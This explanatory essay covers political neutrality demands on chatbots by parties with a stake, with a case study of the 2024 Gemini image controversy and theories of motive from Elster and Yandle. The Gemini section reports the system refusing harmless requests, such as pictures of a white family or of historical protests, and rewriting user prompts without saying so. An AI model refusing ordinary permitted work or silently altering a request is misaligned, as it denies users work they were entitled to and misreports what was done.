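# Political neutrality demands on chatbots from parties who stand to gain

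## What is being demanded of chatbots, and by whom

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language, using a large language model (LLM) that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. People ask chatbots about politics, among other things. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that around 13% of eligible British voters may have used conversational AI to inform their electoral choices. Since 2023, governments, politicians and business rivals have pressed developers to change how chatbots handle politics, often in the name of neutrality. Many of them stood to gain votes, power, money or protection from criticism if the developer gave way. Three episodes supply much of the evidence.

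In February 2024, users of Google's chatbot Gemini found that it drew historical figures as the wrong race. Google halted the image tool after critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke", as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", according to Eastern Mirror (2024), and an Indian minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the chatbot may have broken Indian law. Musk's company xAI sells Grok, which competes with Gemini. Chandrasekhar's government faced a general election that spring.

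On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows federal agencies to buy only LLMs that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order's only example of an ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which Republicans oppose and many of their opponents defend. If developers remove DEI ideas from their products, Republicans gain a political advantage.

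China made its demand earlier, in April 2023, when its internet regulator published draft rules under which AI-generated content should "embody core socialist values" and contain nothing that subverts state power (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). Seven state bodies issued the final version that July. The core socialist values are twelve official values promoted by the Chinese Communist Party, which governs the country and gains protection from criticism when chatbots uphold them.

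### How a developer shapes political answers

These demands would be idle if nobody could alter a chatbot's politics. Developers can, and at several points.

A model is first pre-trained to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This stage exposes it to whatever political balance the text has. Ceron and colleagues sampled the training data of three openly documented models and found that most documents had no political leaning. In the largest collection, 3.84% leaned left and 2.17% leaned right. Across all the collections, left-leaning documents were between 1.66 and 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones. On eight policy issues, the dominant positions in the data had a correlation of 0.88 with the positions the models took. That correlation is strong, but it covers few issues and does not prove that the documents caused the models' positions.

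A model fresh from pre-training continues text, and developers use post-training, or fine-tuning, to make it behave like an assistant. They first train it to imitate sample conversations. Then people or another model compare candidate answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Raters' tastes and written standards can both influence this step. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding its chatbot, Claude, for answers that come closer to a list of written traits, including answering so that nobody could identify Claude as either conservative or liberal. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, presents the company's public rulebook, the Model Spec, as its formal framework for model behaviour.

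Researchers disagree about which stage of training does more to shape a model's political leanings. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven models before and after post-training. The models read short accounts of disputes between two countries and had to pick the one that had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and order to cancel out the effects of both. Before post-training, Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did not lean significantly for or against China. Afterwards it favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models moved towards their maker's country or region, though several of the Chinese ones still ended near neutral.

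Ceron and colleagues, by contrast, found political stances in most models before any post-training. The two results may well be compatible, since one concerns domestic policy and the other disputes between states. Bladon and Bent also used small models, and they acknowledge that a model may have preferences before post-training that a forced choice doesn't reveal. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) suggests that bias builds up over successive stages of training. On its measure, bias was 35.8% after the model learned to copy sample conversations, 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after further reinforcement learning. For someone making a demand, the dispute matters less than it may seem, because the developer controls every stage and post-training is far cheaper to redo than pre-training.

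The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, is an even easier way to encourage neutrality. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says the company first trains Claude for balance, then adds explicit instructions on political neutrality. Anthropic has found that these instructions can make a substantial difference, though Claude sometimes departs from them. Businesses that build their own products on Claude can configure it to reflect other values instead.

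Developers can also block an answer altogether by training the model to refuse certain requests or by placing separate filters on its inputs and outputs. Blunt adjustments like these can misfire. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation that engineers had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He also said that the model had separately become so cautious that it refused harmless prompts.

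The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers to improve their training data, write clear rules for the people who label it, stop illegal output when they discover it and retrain the model to correct the fault. The American order leaves the choice of method to the vendor. It bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor may meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt.

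### Four meanings of neutrality

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Should the government tax carbon emissions to slow climate change?" *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives support for carbon taxes as an example of a question about values, and whether climate change is occurring as an example of a factual one. The user's question involves both, as political questions tend to. The chatbot's answer could be neutral in at least four senses.

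A chatbot asked about a carbon tax could decline to take a side, saying that it does not give opinions on tax policy and perhaps defining the term. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) count this among the safer but least useful approximations of neutrality. They also point out that inaction tends to favour whichever side is already stronger.

A chatbot gives the user more information when it presents both sides of a debate. On a carbon tax, it could say that supporters argue the tax makes polluters pay for the damage they do and lets businesses find the cheapest ways to cut emissions, while opponents argue it raises fuel and heating bills and achieves little if other countries do not follow. Fisher and colleagues call this approach reasonable pluralism, after the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people in a free society will go on disagreeing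 reasonably about how to live. Rawls deliberately left "reasonable" vague, so a developer has to decide which views to include.

Neutrality can also mean treating paired prompts alike, which cannot be judged from a single answer. A tester sends two requests that differ only in their politics, such as for persuasive essays for and against a tax, and compares the help, depth and tone of the results. Two thoroughly one-sided essays pass if they are equally good. Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs on Claude and its competitors.

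Finally, the chatbot could report the facts regardless of whom they favour. It would tell the user that human activity is the main cause of recent warming, that carbon pricing generally lowers emissions, and that in rich countries a carbon tax usually takes a larger share of income from poorer households unless the government returns the revenue. Some of these facts help supporters of the tax and some help opponents, and the chatbot doesn't try to balance them. OpenAI (2025) applies the same idea to a more uncomfortable question in an edition of its Model Spec. If a user asks for average test scores by ethnicity, refusing counts as a violation, and the correct response is to give the figures with some context.

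These meanings conflict when one side's case depends on a factual mistake. For example, some opponents of carbon taxes argue that the warming is natural. An answer that gives this claim equal standing misleads the user, a fault that Fisher and colleagues discuss as "both-sidesism". An answer that omits or corrects the claim will seem biased to those opponents. The paired essays raise the same problem, because if the evidence on some point favors one side, a chatbot can make the essays equally strong only by padding one or holding back in the other. It could treat both users the same by refusing to write either essay, but then neither user would learn anything.

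Two models in Anthropic's results scored nearly the same on one meaning of neutrality but very differently on another. Grok 4 acknowledged opposing views in 34% of its answers and Llama 4, a model from Meta, in 31%. On even-handedness between paired prompts, Grok 4 scored 96% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic's ranking deserves some caution because the company graded its own product alongside its rivals' and used one of its own models as the main grader. Self-interest is less likely to explain the gap between the two measures, since both models belong to competitors.

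An instruction to "be neutral" can't be followed until someone chooses what it means. The American order demands both truth and nonpartisanship but doesn't say which takes priority when they conflict. A party that dislikes a particular answer can usually find a meaning of "neutral" that the answer violates.

### Conflict of interest and disagreement about the good

A party has a conflict of interest when it judges a matter in which it stands to gain, whether or not it judges honestly. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from that company's case even if she would rule fairly, because nobody else could be sure of it.

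People also disagree about what is good when none of them stands to gain. Google's view was that a user who asks for pictures of football players, with no further detail, may want to see a range of people. Someone else might think a tool should never adjust for race unless the user asks it to. Two people with no stake in Google or xAI could disagree about this. Stray and colleagues recorded disputes of this kind among 7,434 American survey participants, who had little to gain from a chatbot's wording. One of them read an answer that gave each side of the school voucher debate a paragraph and objected to the balance itself, writing that "there are not two sides of this coin".

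The demands in the three episodes combine conviction and self-interest. Political parties form around views of what is good, so a change that a politician believes in very often helps the politician's party. Pressing a company also takes effort, and people with something to gain are more likely to make it. There is also no agreed standard to appeal to, and Anthropic concedes that no accepted definition of political bias exists. Stray and colleagues borrow a remedy from Rawls, the "veil of ignorance", under which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society and so cannot tailor the rules to their advantage. No one in these episodes met that condition, since the White House knew its own party and Musk knew he had a chatbot to sell.

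Developers also have interests. Google was defending a product when it apologised. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its scores in November 2025, after David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had publicly accused it of pushing liberal ideology. Anthropic says it began training for even-handedness in early 2024, well before the order, and it also wants customers from across the political spectrum.

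Why a party makes a demand and whether the demand is justified are separate questions, and evidence on one is often weak evidence on the other. Google admitted that Gemini's pictures were inaccurate, and they would have been just as inaccurate if no competitor had profited from the embarrassment.

China's case differs from the others because its rules are not presented as neutral between parties. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires providers to uphold the core socialist values and prohibits, among other things, content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or harms the nation's image. A chatbot that gave the Communist Party's opponents equal room to argue for overthrowing that system would break the rules. Parts of the text nonetheless resemble demands made in Washington. Article 4 also calls for measures to prevent discrimination by race and sex and to make output more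 accurate, and Article 7 calls for truth and objectivity in training data.

The Chinese rules belong in the comparison because the demand has the same structure. A party in power tells developers what their models may produce, developers comply using the same tools as developers elsewhere, and the party benefits from the rule it wrote. When a government asks for neutrality, observers have to work out whether neutrality is its aim or a cover for something else. The Chinese rules state the values they favour, so the remaining uncertainty is how far the officials who wrote them believe in those values.

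## How self-interest and conviction combine, in theory

Officials who write a party's values into law may believe in those values, benefit from them, or both, and the wording of the law doesn't show which. Motives are just as hard to infer from less openly ideological demands. Suppose a political party complains that a chatbot's answers about immigration are biased against it and demands that the developer correct them. Self-interest and conviction could combine in that demand in four ways.

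A party's leaders may complain that a chatbot's answers are slanted when they privately think the answers are fair and want more flattering ones. In that case, the complaint is a pretext. Or they may believe the answers are slanted and be just as ready to object if the slant helped them. They still gain if the developer gives in, but that isn't why they demand the change.

Motivated reasoning falls between lying and plain sincerity. A party's leaders notice every answer that treats their own side harshly, overlook the ones that treat their opponents harshly, and honestly conclude that the chatbot is biased. They would have missed a slant in their favor just as honestly. The party may also be a coalition, in which ordinary members believe the complaint while strategists support it for the votes they expect it to bring. A company with a competing chatbot may join in, hoping to win customers.

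People can slide between these states. In *Alchemies of the Mind* (1997), the social theorist Jon Elster separates misrepresentation, in which people deceive others about their motives, from transmutation, in which they deceive themselves. He cites a suggestion from research on wage negotiations that negotiators pick the comparisons that suit them, forget that they did so, and come to see those comparisons as fair. In *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (2005), the French translation of a 1995 essay, Elster also quotes the politician and writer Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought that parties act without conviction less often than people suppose, because politicians are good at forming temporary convictions that match their interests. If he was right, outright pretext may be the rarest of the four, and a critic who tries to catch a party lying will often fail even when self-interest is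 the main reason for its position.

### Believers and profiteers behind the same rule

The best-known account of the coalition is Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle, an economist, was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. He had spent part of the 1970s reviewing proposed regulations for the government, assuming that regulators chose expensive rules because they did not understand economics. He found that many of them understood it well, and that some of the companies that would bear the costs were afraid he would get the rules withdrawn.

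Yandle took his title from laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws out of religious conviction. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors one day a week.

The process starts with a problem that already worries much of the public, such as drunkenness. A group with moral standing proposes a solution, which gives politicians a respectable reason to adopt it. The same solution also moves money from one group to another, in this case from bartenders to bootleggers. Politicians need resources to get elected, and a small, well-organised group that expects to profit is well placed to supply them. The officials who will run the scheme go along with it if it is easy to administer. Yandle thought officials prefer simple, uniform rules because these leave fewer decisions to get wrong, are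 easier to enforce and don't anger powerful legislators. Once the rule exists, the moral group and the group that profits both defend it against reformers.

Nobody in such a coalition has to lie, because the Baptists believe what they say and the bootleggers can keep quiet. An observer who interviews the campaigners will find conviction, and one who traces who profits will find self-interest, so both motives can be present in the same campaign.

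A campaign for neutral chatbots could work like this, with offended users as the Baptists and a rival developer as the bootlegger. But neutrality is harder to check than whether a bar is open on a Sunday, because "neutral" has several meanings and testing a chatbot against even one of them takes a lot of work. Officials who want to avoid that work would have to reduce neutrality to something easy to check, such as whether a vendor has supplied the right documents.

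Yandle himself called the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), while noting that other scholars had used it to explain things as different as antitrust law and the North American trade agreement NAFTA. That range is partly a weakness. Nearly every rule makes somebody better off, so an observer who looks for a bootlegger will usually find one, and finding one does not show that the bootlegger had any influence. The theory works better as a warning against assuming that everyone in a campaign has the same motive.

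*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review by another economist who served in several American administrations, adds that such coalitions are universal but the winning moral arguments vary greatly by administration. A company that wants protection therefore has good reason to find new Baptists when the administration changes.

### Why self-interested people argue from principle

Unlike bootleggers, who can stay silent, politicians usually have to give reasons. Elster asked why people who want something for themselves argue for it on principle when they could bargain or call a vote. He drew his examples mainly from the constitutional assemblies in Philadelphia in 1787 and Paris from 1789 to 1791. To keep the problem simple, he assumed that speakers care only about their own interests, which he admitted is unrealistic.

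Suppose a group wants a policy because it will profit from it. The group looks for what Elster calls an impartial equivalent, an argument that supports the same policy, or one close to it, without mentioning the group's interest. It has many to choose from, because sharing by need, by merit, equally or by lottery are all impartial principles that give different results. At the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia, large states wanted Senate seats in proportion to population and appealed to the equal treatment of individuals, while small states wanted the same number of seats each and appealed to the equal treatment of states. Both principles were respectable, but each side used the one that gave it more power. A party that complains about a chatbot can choose in the same way among the several meanings of neutrality.

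Elster gives several reasons why people present self-interest as principle. People who seem principled look unwilling to compromise, so their opponents may give way. This is especially useful to those with little bargaining power. Public-spirited language also makes it harder for voters and rival groups to discover a private deal, and it can win over listeners who have no stake. Speakers may also fear disapproval if they openly ask for a benefit, or may want to let the losing side give in without humiliation.

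All of these reasons depend on some people being sincerely impartial. If everyone knew that everyone else was selfish, appeals to principle would persuade no one, so speakers would gain nothing by inventing principles. Widespread hypocrisy about neutrality is therefore evidence that at least some of the audience cares about neutrality.

An argument that fits the speaker's interest perfectly makes listeners suspicious, so a speaker who borrows impartial language does better to give up part of what they want. *Alchemies of the Mind* calls this the imperfection constraint. If the rich propose a tax cut for all of the rich and nobody else, few people will believe that they mean to help the poor, even if they can produce an economic theory to support the claim. They would do better to propose a cut for some of the rich and some of the poor.

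Elster gives the example of Yale University in the 1920s. Yale's administrators wanted to admit fewer Jewish students, but a recent scandal at Harvard had made an open quota unattractive. They adopted a policy of geographical diversity instead, which reduced admissions from New York, where many Jewish applicants lived. The policy also helped some Jewish applicants from the Midwest and hurt some Protestants from the Northeast. Those exceptions made it less effective at reducing Jewish admissions but much better at hiding that aim.

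A speaker who has adopted a principle comes under pressure to apply it even when it is inconvenient, since people who keep changing their justifications lose credibility. Elster calls this the consistency constraint. It is weaker than it sounds because, as Elster points out in the earlier essay, a speaker can win over neutral listeners with a good argument even if they know he is selfish and argued the opposite last week. He needs consistency only if he wants them to believe he is sincere, so the constraint depends on an audience that remembers what he said before and cares why he said it.

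Elster thinks these pressures make decisions fairer on average than open bargaining would, because the powerful have to give something up to look impartial. He calls this the civilising force of hypocrisy and acknowledges that the claim is speculative. The drawback, he says, is that politicians who publicly commit to a principle find it hard to back down. In Paris, they tried to outdo one another until some could no longer abandon positions they had adopted as tactics.

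### What a demand reveals about the party that makes it

Observers can put a rough number on how much they learn from a demand by using Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it 50% likely that a party is sincere about chatbot neutrality and 50% likely that it is opportunist. The party then demands a change that would help it. Sincere parties make such a demand with probability 0.9, and so do opportunists. Bayes' rule divides the probability that the party is sincere and makes the demand by the total probability of the demand:

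(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.50

The observer has learned nothing. Now suppose that the party demands a change that would hurt it, for example by asking a developer to correct an answer that wrongly flatters its own record. Sincere parties do this with probability 0.6, since even they find it unpleasant, and opportunists with probability 0.1:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 0.86

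The estimate rises to about 86%. The observer can see this more easily by imagining 100 parties, half of each kind. The last row of the table covers the parties that could have made the demand against their own interest but didn't.

| What the party does | Sincere parties (of 50) | Opportunist parties (of 50) | Chance that it is sincere |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Makes a demand that helps it | 45 | 45 | 50% |
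| Makes a demand that hurts it | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| Passes up a demand that would hurt it | 20 | 45 | 31% |

Silence is evidence too, although it is weaker, because plenty of sincere parties also stay quiet.

The starting estimate matters a great deal. A cynic who began at 20% would stay there after the helpful demand and rise only to 60% after the harmful one. Cynics and supporters can therefore reason correctly about a party's self-serving demands for years without coming any closer to agreement.

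Opportunists can also learn to make occasional demands against their own interests to look sincere. If they do so with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, the estimated probability that a party making such a demand is sincere falls from 86% to 67%.

The example leaves out motivated reasoning. A party that honestly fails to notice slant in its own favour will behave like the opportunists in the table. A low score may therefore mean only that the party applies its principle to one side, so it does not prove that the party is lying.

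### Six tests of motive

In all three episodes, the parties making the demands stood to gain. By the logic of the example, the demands alone should barely change an observer's opinion of whether those parties are sincere. The observer has to look for other things that sincere parties would do differently from opportunistic ones, and six are worth checking.

The reversal test follows from the consistency constraint. The observer asks whether the party would make the same demand if it helped the other side, and looks for a real case in which the party had the chance to do so. A party that objects when a chatbot refuses to praise its leader should also object when the chatbot refuses to praise the leader's opponent. Exactly matching cases are rare, and a party can always point to some difference. It may also reasonably assume that its opponents will complain for themselves. The test works badly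 on a party that demands a particular set of values instead of neutrality, because someone who thinks socialism is right isn't a hypocrite for failing to demand equal promotion of capitalism.

A party's willingness to accept a loss is the evidence that raised the estimate to 86%. It might lose votes, money or the goodwill of allies, and what counts is the loss it expected at the time. An apparent sacrifice can also serve a party's interests. In 1791 the radical deputy Maximilien Robespierre persuaded the French assembly to bar its own members from the next legislature. A legislature of newcomers would be weaker, and the radicals expected their political club, the Jacobins, to gain influence as a result. Even a sincere sacrifice can be unfair. Elster quotes the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who knew of men so anxious to avoid favouring themselves that they became unjust in the opposite direction.

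Timing can help distinguish conviction from self-interest, because a conviction should exist before there is a reward for voicing it. If a politician first worries about chatbots a month before an election, or a businessman does so in the week he launches a competing product, it is natural to suspect self-interest. A record of making the same complaint for years without benefit suggests conviction. But a scandal often creates the grievance and the opportunity to gain from it at the same time. Nobody could have complained about Gemini's pictures before Google released the tool. Politicians also have limited time and tend to raise a subject when the public is already paying attention, whatever their motives.

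The wording of a demand can also hint at its motive. A party that cares about neutrality has no reason to name only its opponents' ideas as violations, while a party seeking advantage may do so. One-sided wording can still be innocent if its author is responding to a real abuse that happened to come from one side. Even-handed wording reveals little about motive, because skilled opportunists use it too, as Yale's administrators did. American states used literacy tests, which mentioned neither race nor religion, to keep black and Catholic citizens from voting.

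The fit between complaint and remedy is harder to fake, because a good fit requires the party to give up something it wants. If the complaint is that a chatbot invents facts, the remedy should make it more accurate. A remedy that also removes accurate criticism of the government goes further than the complaint justifies. In 1996, kidnappers in Costa Rica demanded a $1 million ransom along with lower food prices, a higher minimum wage and the release of prisoners. They settled for $200,000 and dropped the other demands, and the authorities concluded that the politics had been a cover. A bad fit can also have more ordinary causes. Yandle describes officials who made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every chimney, although a target for the whole plant would have achieved as much for far less money. He says officials choose such rules because they are easy to enforce.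 Haste, compromise and limited legal powers can also lead an honest party to propose a clumsy remedy.

People may admit in private what they would not say in public. The Philadelphia convention met behind closed doors, and the southern delegates made little effort to defend slavery as morally acceptable. They threatened to leave the Union and warned that their states might reject the constitution. Elster thinks a public debate might have forced them to be less blunt. He believes that in Paris in 1789, where the public watched from the galleries, many delegates voted against a second chamber partly because they feared for their lives. Some admitted this in letters to their wives but spoke of the public interest in the assembly. Courts value such records when deciding whether an official's stated reason is a pretext.

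Private records are not always frank either. People show off to colleagues, and a delegate who had taken a bribe might tell his wife he had acted out of fear. Leakers can choose which documents to release. Even an honest internal memo can't rule out motivated reasoning, because its author may have deceived himself before he wrote it.

The six tests overlap, which makes it easy to become overconfident. If each test favoured opportunism by only two to one, and the six were independent, the combined odds would be 64 to 1. But a single election can explain a demand's timing, its wording and how little the party loses by making it, so an observer who treats these as three separate pieces of evidence counts the election three times.

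### Whether motive matters

A demand can be sound even if the motive of the party making it fails these tests. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Gemini's pictures, for instance, were inaccurate no matter who gained by saying so. Interested parties can even be unusually good at finding faults, because they have the most reason to look. A rule that only disinterested people may complain would silence the people with the most to lose from a biased chatbot, along with those who have the most to gain from a compliant one.

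Both sides can also dismiss each other's claims by pointing to motives. A developer accused of bias can reply that its accusers want votes, and the accusers can reply that the developer wants to protect its product. Both replies may be true, but they don't establish whether the chatbot is biased.

A party's motive matters when it asks people to take its word. A listener can check an argument without trusting the person who makes it. But if a party announces that its own tests found a slant and refuses to release the prompts, the listener can rely only on the party's honesty, and the party's interest in the result is a sound reason to doubt the claim. That doubt still doesn't establish that the chatbot is fair.

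The best reason to care about a party's motive for demanding a rule is that it may affect how the rule is enforced. A precise rule, such as one that requires a chatbot to give the correct voting date, leaves the enforcer little discretion. "Be neutral" leaves almost everything to the enforcer, who decides which complaints to investigate and which meaning of neutrality to apply. A party that wanted the rule in order to hurt its opponents is likely to use that discretion against them. An official can therefore be reasonable in defending the text of a rule even when a critic has good reason to worry about the people who will interpret it.

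Yandle reviews research that supports part of this reply. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran found that the FTC's regulation followed the balance of conservatives and liberals on the congressional committees that oversaw it. Roger Faith and two colleagues found that the agency was less likely to act against companies based in the districts of congressmen on those committees. Yandle's own work suggested that enforcement also shifted when the chairmanship passed between the parties. However, the agency was enforcing trade law, and the studies measured the influence of its supervisors at the time, who were not necessarily the people who had first demanded or written the rules.

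A sincere believer who is certain that only the other side spreads propaganda may enforce a neutrality rule more harshly than a cynic, who at least worries about being caught. Elster's consistency constraint implies that the cynic may also have to follow his own principle, provided that a court or the press can hold him to it. A more precise rule reduces the danger from both. Parties that expect to lose an election someday have a selfish reason to want that precision, since their opponents will then decide what "neutral" means.

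## The Gemini image controversy of 2024

The critics' motives are easier to separate from the merits of their complaint in the Gemini episode, because Google admitted the fault within days. Google had enabled its chatbot to generate pictures of people at the start of February 2024. About three weeks later, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, posted images showing America's Founding Fathers as black, the Pope as a woman and a Nazi-era German soldier with dark skin (Michigan Public, 2024, *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*).

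### The pictures, the refusals and the pause

Reporters' tests showed that Gemini produced historically false images, but the popular claim that it couldn't draw white people at all was too strong. In *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, Robertson described asking for "a US senator from the 1800s" and getting what looked like Black and Native American women. The first female senator, a white woman, served in 1922. A colleague asked for a German soldier from 1943 and got a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. But a request for the Founding Fathers returned almost only white men, and when the Daily Dot asked for a photo of "an American", one of the four people shown was a white man. The Associated Press could not confirm which prompts had produced the most notorious pictures.

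Gemini also refused some requests outright. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* described a user who asked for a white family and was told that Gemini could not make images that specify race. Gemini drew a Black family when asked, so it did not treat the paired prompts alike. Other refusals had no obvious partisan pattern. Gemini declined the Associated Press's requests for pictures of the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests and Tiananmen Square. A tool built to please the American left would be unlikely to refuse to depict the George Floyd protests.

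In its first statement, on 21 February, Google admitted "inaccuracies" but said that showing a wide range of people was generally a good thing. The next morning it paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people. On 23 February its senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan said Gemini had shown a range of people where it shouldn't have and had been too cautious. He added that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that, and that Google had never wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group. These two faults don't quite explain why Gemini treated requests for white and Black families differently, unless the model had learned to treat the word "white" as more sensitive than "Black", which would be the bias critics were complaining about.

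Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, went further four days later, telling staff that some answers had "shown bias" and that this was completely unacceptable. Co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had "definitely messed up", mostly through poor testing, and that people had good reasons to be upset, according to Fortune (2024). Pichai hoped to relaunch the feature within weeks, but Google did not begin restoring pictures of people until late August.

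### From a request to a false picture

When a user asked Gemini for a picture, a language model expanded the request and passed the longer version to Imagen 2, a separate model that generated the image. This kind of rewriting is common and usually harmless. When Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 to "generate a banana", it expanded the prompt into a short paragraph describing the banana's colour, peel and background. It added the word "diverse" when they asked for "a group of rich people" but not when they asked for "rich people", so a trivial change of wording could determine whether the adjustment was made.

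Developers add such words because image models tend to draw whatever was most common in their training pictures. Robertson cites a Washington Post investigation in which prompts such as "a productive person" produced only white people, almost all of them men. Another reason, according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, is that the chatbot rarely knows who the user is or whom they expect to see, so showing several different people makes it more likely that one will suit.

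The most detailed account of Google's version comes from the commentator Mike Solana, a fierce critic of the company's diversity policies who relied on unnamed employees. According to Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, Gemini turned "show me an auto mechanic" into requests for an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, an African American woman holding a wrench and a Native American in a hard hat. Mechanics come from every background, so nobody would call those pictures false. The same procedure gives a very different result for Robertson's senator:

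1. The user types "generate a picture of a US senator from the 1800s".
2. The language model writes several fuller requests and adds an ethnicity or sex to each, for example "a Native American woman serving as a US senator in the 1800s". Google has not published its instructions, so this wording is a reconstruction from Solana's example.
3. Imagen 2 receives the rewritten request and draws what it describes. It does not check whether such a senator ever existed.
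4. Gemini presents the results as "diverse" senators, a word the user never typed.

The mistake happens at the second step. The rewriting model treats "senator in the 1800s" like "mechanic", although law and custom kept nearly everyone except white men out of the Senate at the time. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024) offers some support, reporting that ImageFX, another Google tool built on Imagen 2, produced historically plausible pictures when asked for people in medieval England. Imagen 2 could evidently depict the past well enough when Gemini wasn't editing the request.

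Gemini's replies sometimes revealed that the system had edited users' requests. Know Your Meme records a user who asked for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early Silicon Valley company. Gemini declined but offered a description with the "diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", though the user had mentioned none. The Daily Wire reported that Gemini, after some prodding, listed the words it had added to a request for a leprechaun. This is weaker evidence because chatbots often invent explanations of their own behaviour.

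It is harder to establish why nobody fixed the problem before launch. Solana's sources said that colleagues had warned the team about it. Block and Reingold (2024), in *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, quoted former employees who blamed a culture that put diversity ahead of excellence. Dave Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that Google probably hadn't given its staff the resources to do the job properly in the time available. These explanations are compatible, because a hurried company tests first for the embarrassments it fears most, and Google seems to have been much less worried about pictures with too much diversity than about pictures with too little.

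### Who complained, and what they stood to gain

Musk had an obvious commercial stake in his rival chatbot, Grok, and the outrage also drew attention to X, where his own posts amplified it. On the day Google paused the feature, he wrote that it was perhaps now clear why Grok was so important and announced that a new version was due in two weeks (Benzinga, 2024). He also extended the charge to Google's search results, Facebook, Instagram and Wikipedia, according to SlashGear's *Elon Musk Escalates His War With Google After Latest AI Accusations*.

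Andrew Torba, founder of the right-wing network Gab, also had a rival product, and he boasted that it had no problem generating white people, the Daily Dot reported. Platformer noted that Gab had launched 91 chatbots over the previous month with explicit instructions to deny the Holocaust. Someone who objects to Gemini's images of Black Nazis because they falsify history should object far more to Holocaust denial, so Torba was probably not motivated by historical accuracy.

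Republican politicians faced an election in November. House Republicans shared a newspaper's front page about the pictures with the caption "Joe Biden's America". JD Vance, then a senator, called for Google's breakup in an interview (Fox Business, *Ohio senator demands Google 'breakup' amid Gemini debacle*). Senator Josh Hawley demanded that Pichai testify under oath and repeated his call to repeal Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post (Hawley's office, 2024). Jim Jordan, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, asked Google's parent company for records of any White House influence on Gemini (House Judiciary Committee, 2024). In April, conservative groups urged Jordan to hold a hearing and predicted that technology companies would try to "throw the election to the Democrats" (Hubbard, 2024, *Conservatives Urge House to Hold Hearing on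 Google Gemini*).

Commentators could gain readers by criticizing Gemini. Stratechery, Ben Thompson's technology business newsletter, first accused Google of timidity and, after seeing Gemini's text answers, called for Pichai's removal. But any scandal attracts readers, so this incentive does little to explain why commentators chose Gemini. Some investors had more at stake. Shaun Maguire, a former partner at Google's investment arm, said the pictures revealed a broken culture, according to The Patriot Post's *Google Insiders Spill It on the AI Fiasco*. He had since joined Sequoia Capital, which took part in a funding round for xAI in May 2024.

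Many people who complained had no visible stake. One user who posted the images of German soldiers wrote that portraying diversity was good in certain cases, but that Gemini had done it without nuance. Sourojit Ghosh, a University of Washington researcher who studies bias in image generators, told the Associated Press he was disappointed that Google wouldn't promise to prevent more inaccurate or offensive pictures. He thought accuracy was a fairly low bar for a company with so much data.

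### The complaint and the demands that followed it

One reason to think the critics were sincere is that the fault was real, as people with no wish to help the American right confirmed. Robertson thought right-wing figures had promoted much of the controversy but still concluded that "inaccuracy" was about the right word. Google also admitted the fault against its own interest. Solana put the fall in its market value at more than $70 billion, and Pichai conceded more to critics by using the word "bias" than the company had in its public apologies. He was writing to staff, although the chief executive of such a large company must expect a memo like that to leak. Musk's record also suggests he was sincere. In December 2022, about three months before he set up xAI, he warned that training AI to be "woke" was deadly.

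The argument that politicians exploited the controversy rests on what they demanded. Hawley's call to repeal Section 230 was a poor fit for the complaint. Platformer observed that the law probably doesn't protect chatbots, so repealing it would have changed little for Gemini while exposing countless websites to lawsuits. Breaking up Google wouldn't have stopped a language model from adding words to a request. Jordan made his demand under a subpoena from February 2023, a year before Gemini generated its first image of a person. All three men seem to have attached the pictures to campaigns they were already running against technology companies. This was opportunistic in a sense, but a politician who sincerely held these views would also have used a good example when one appeared.

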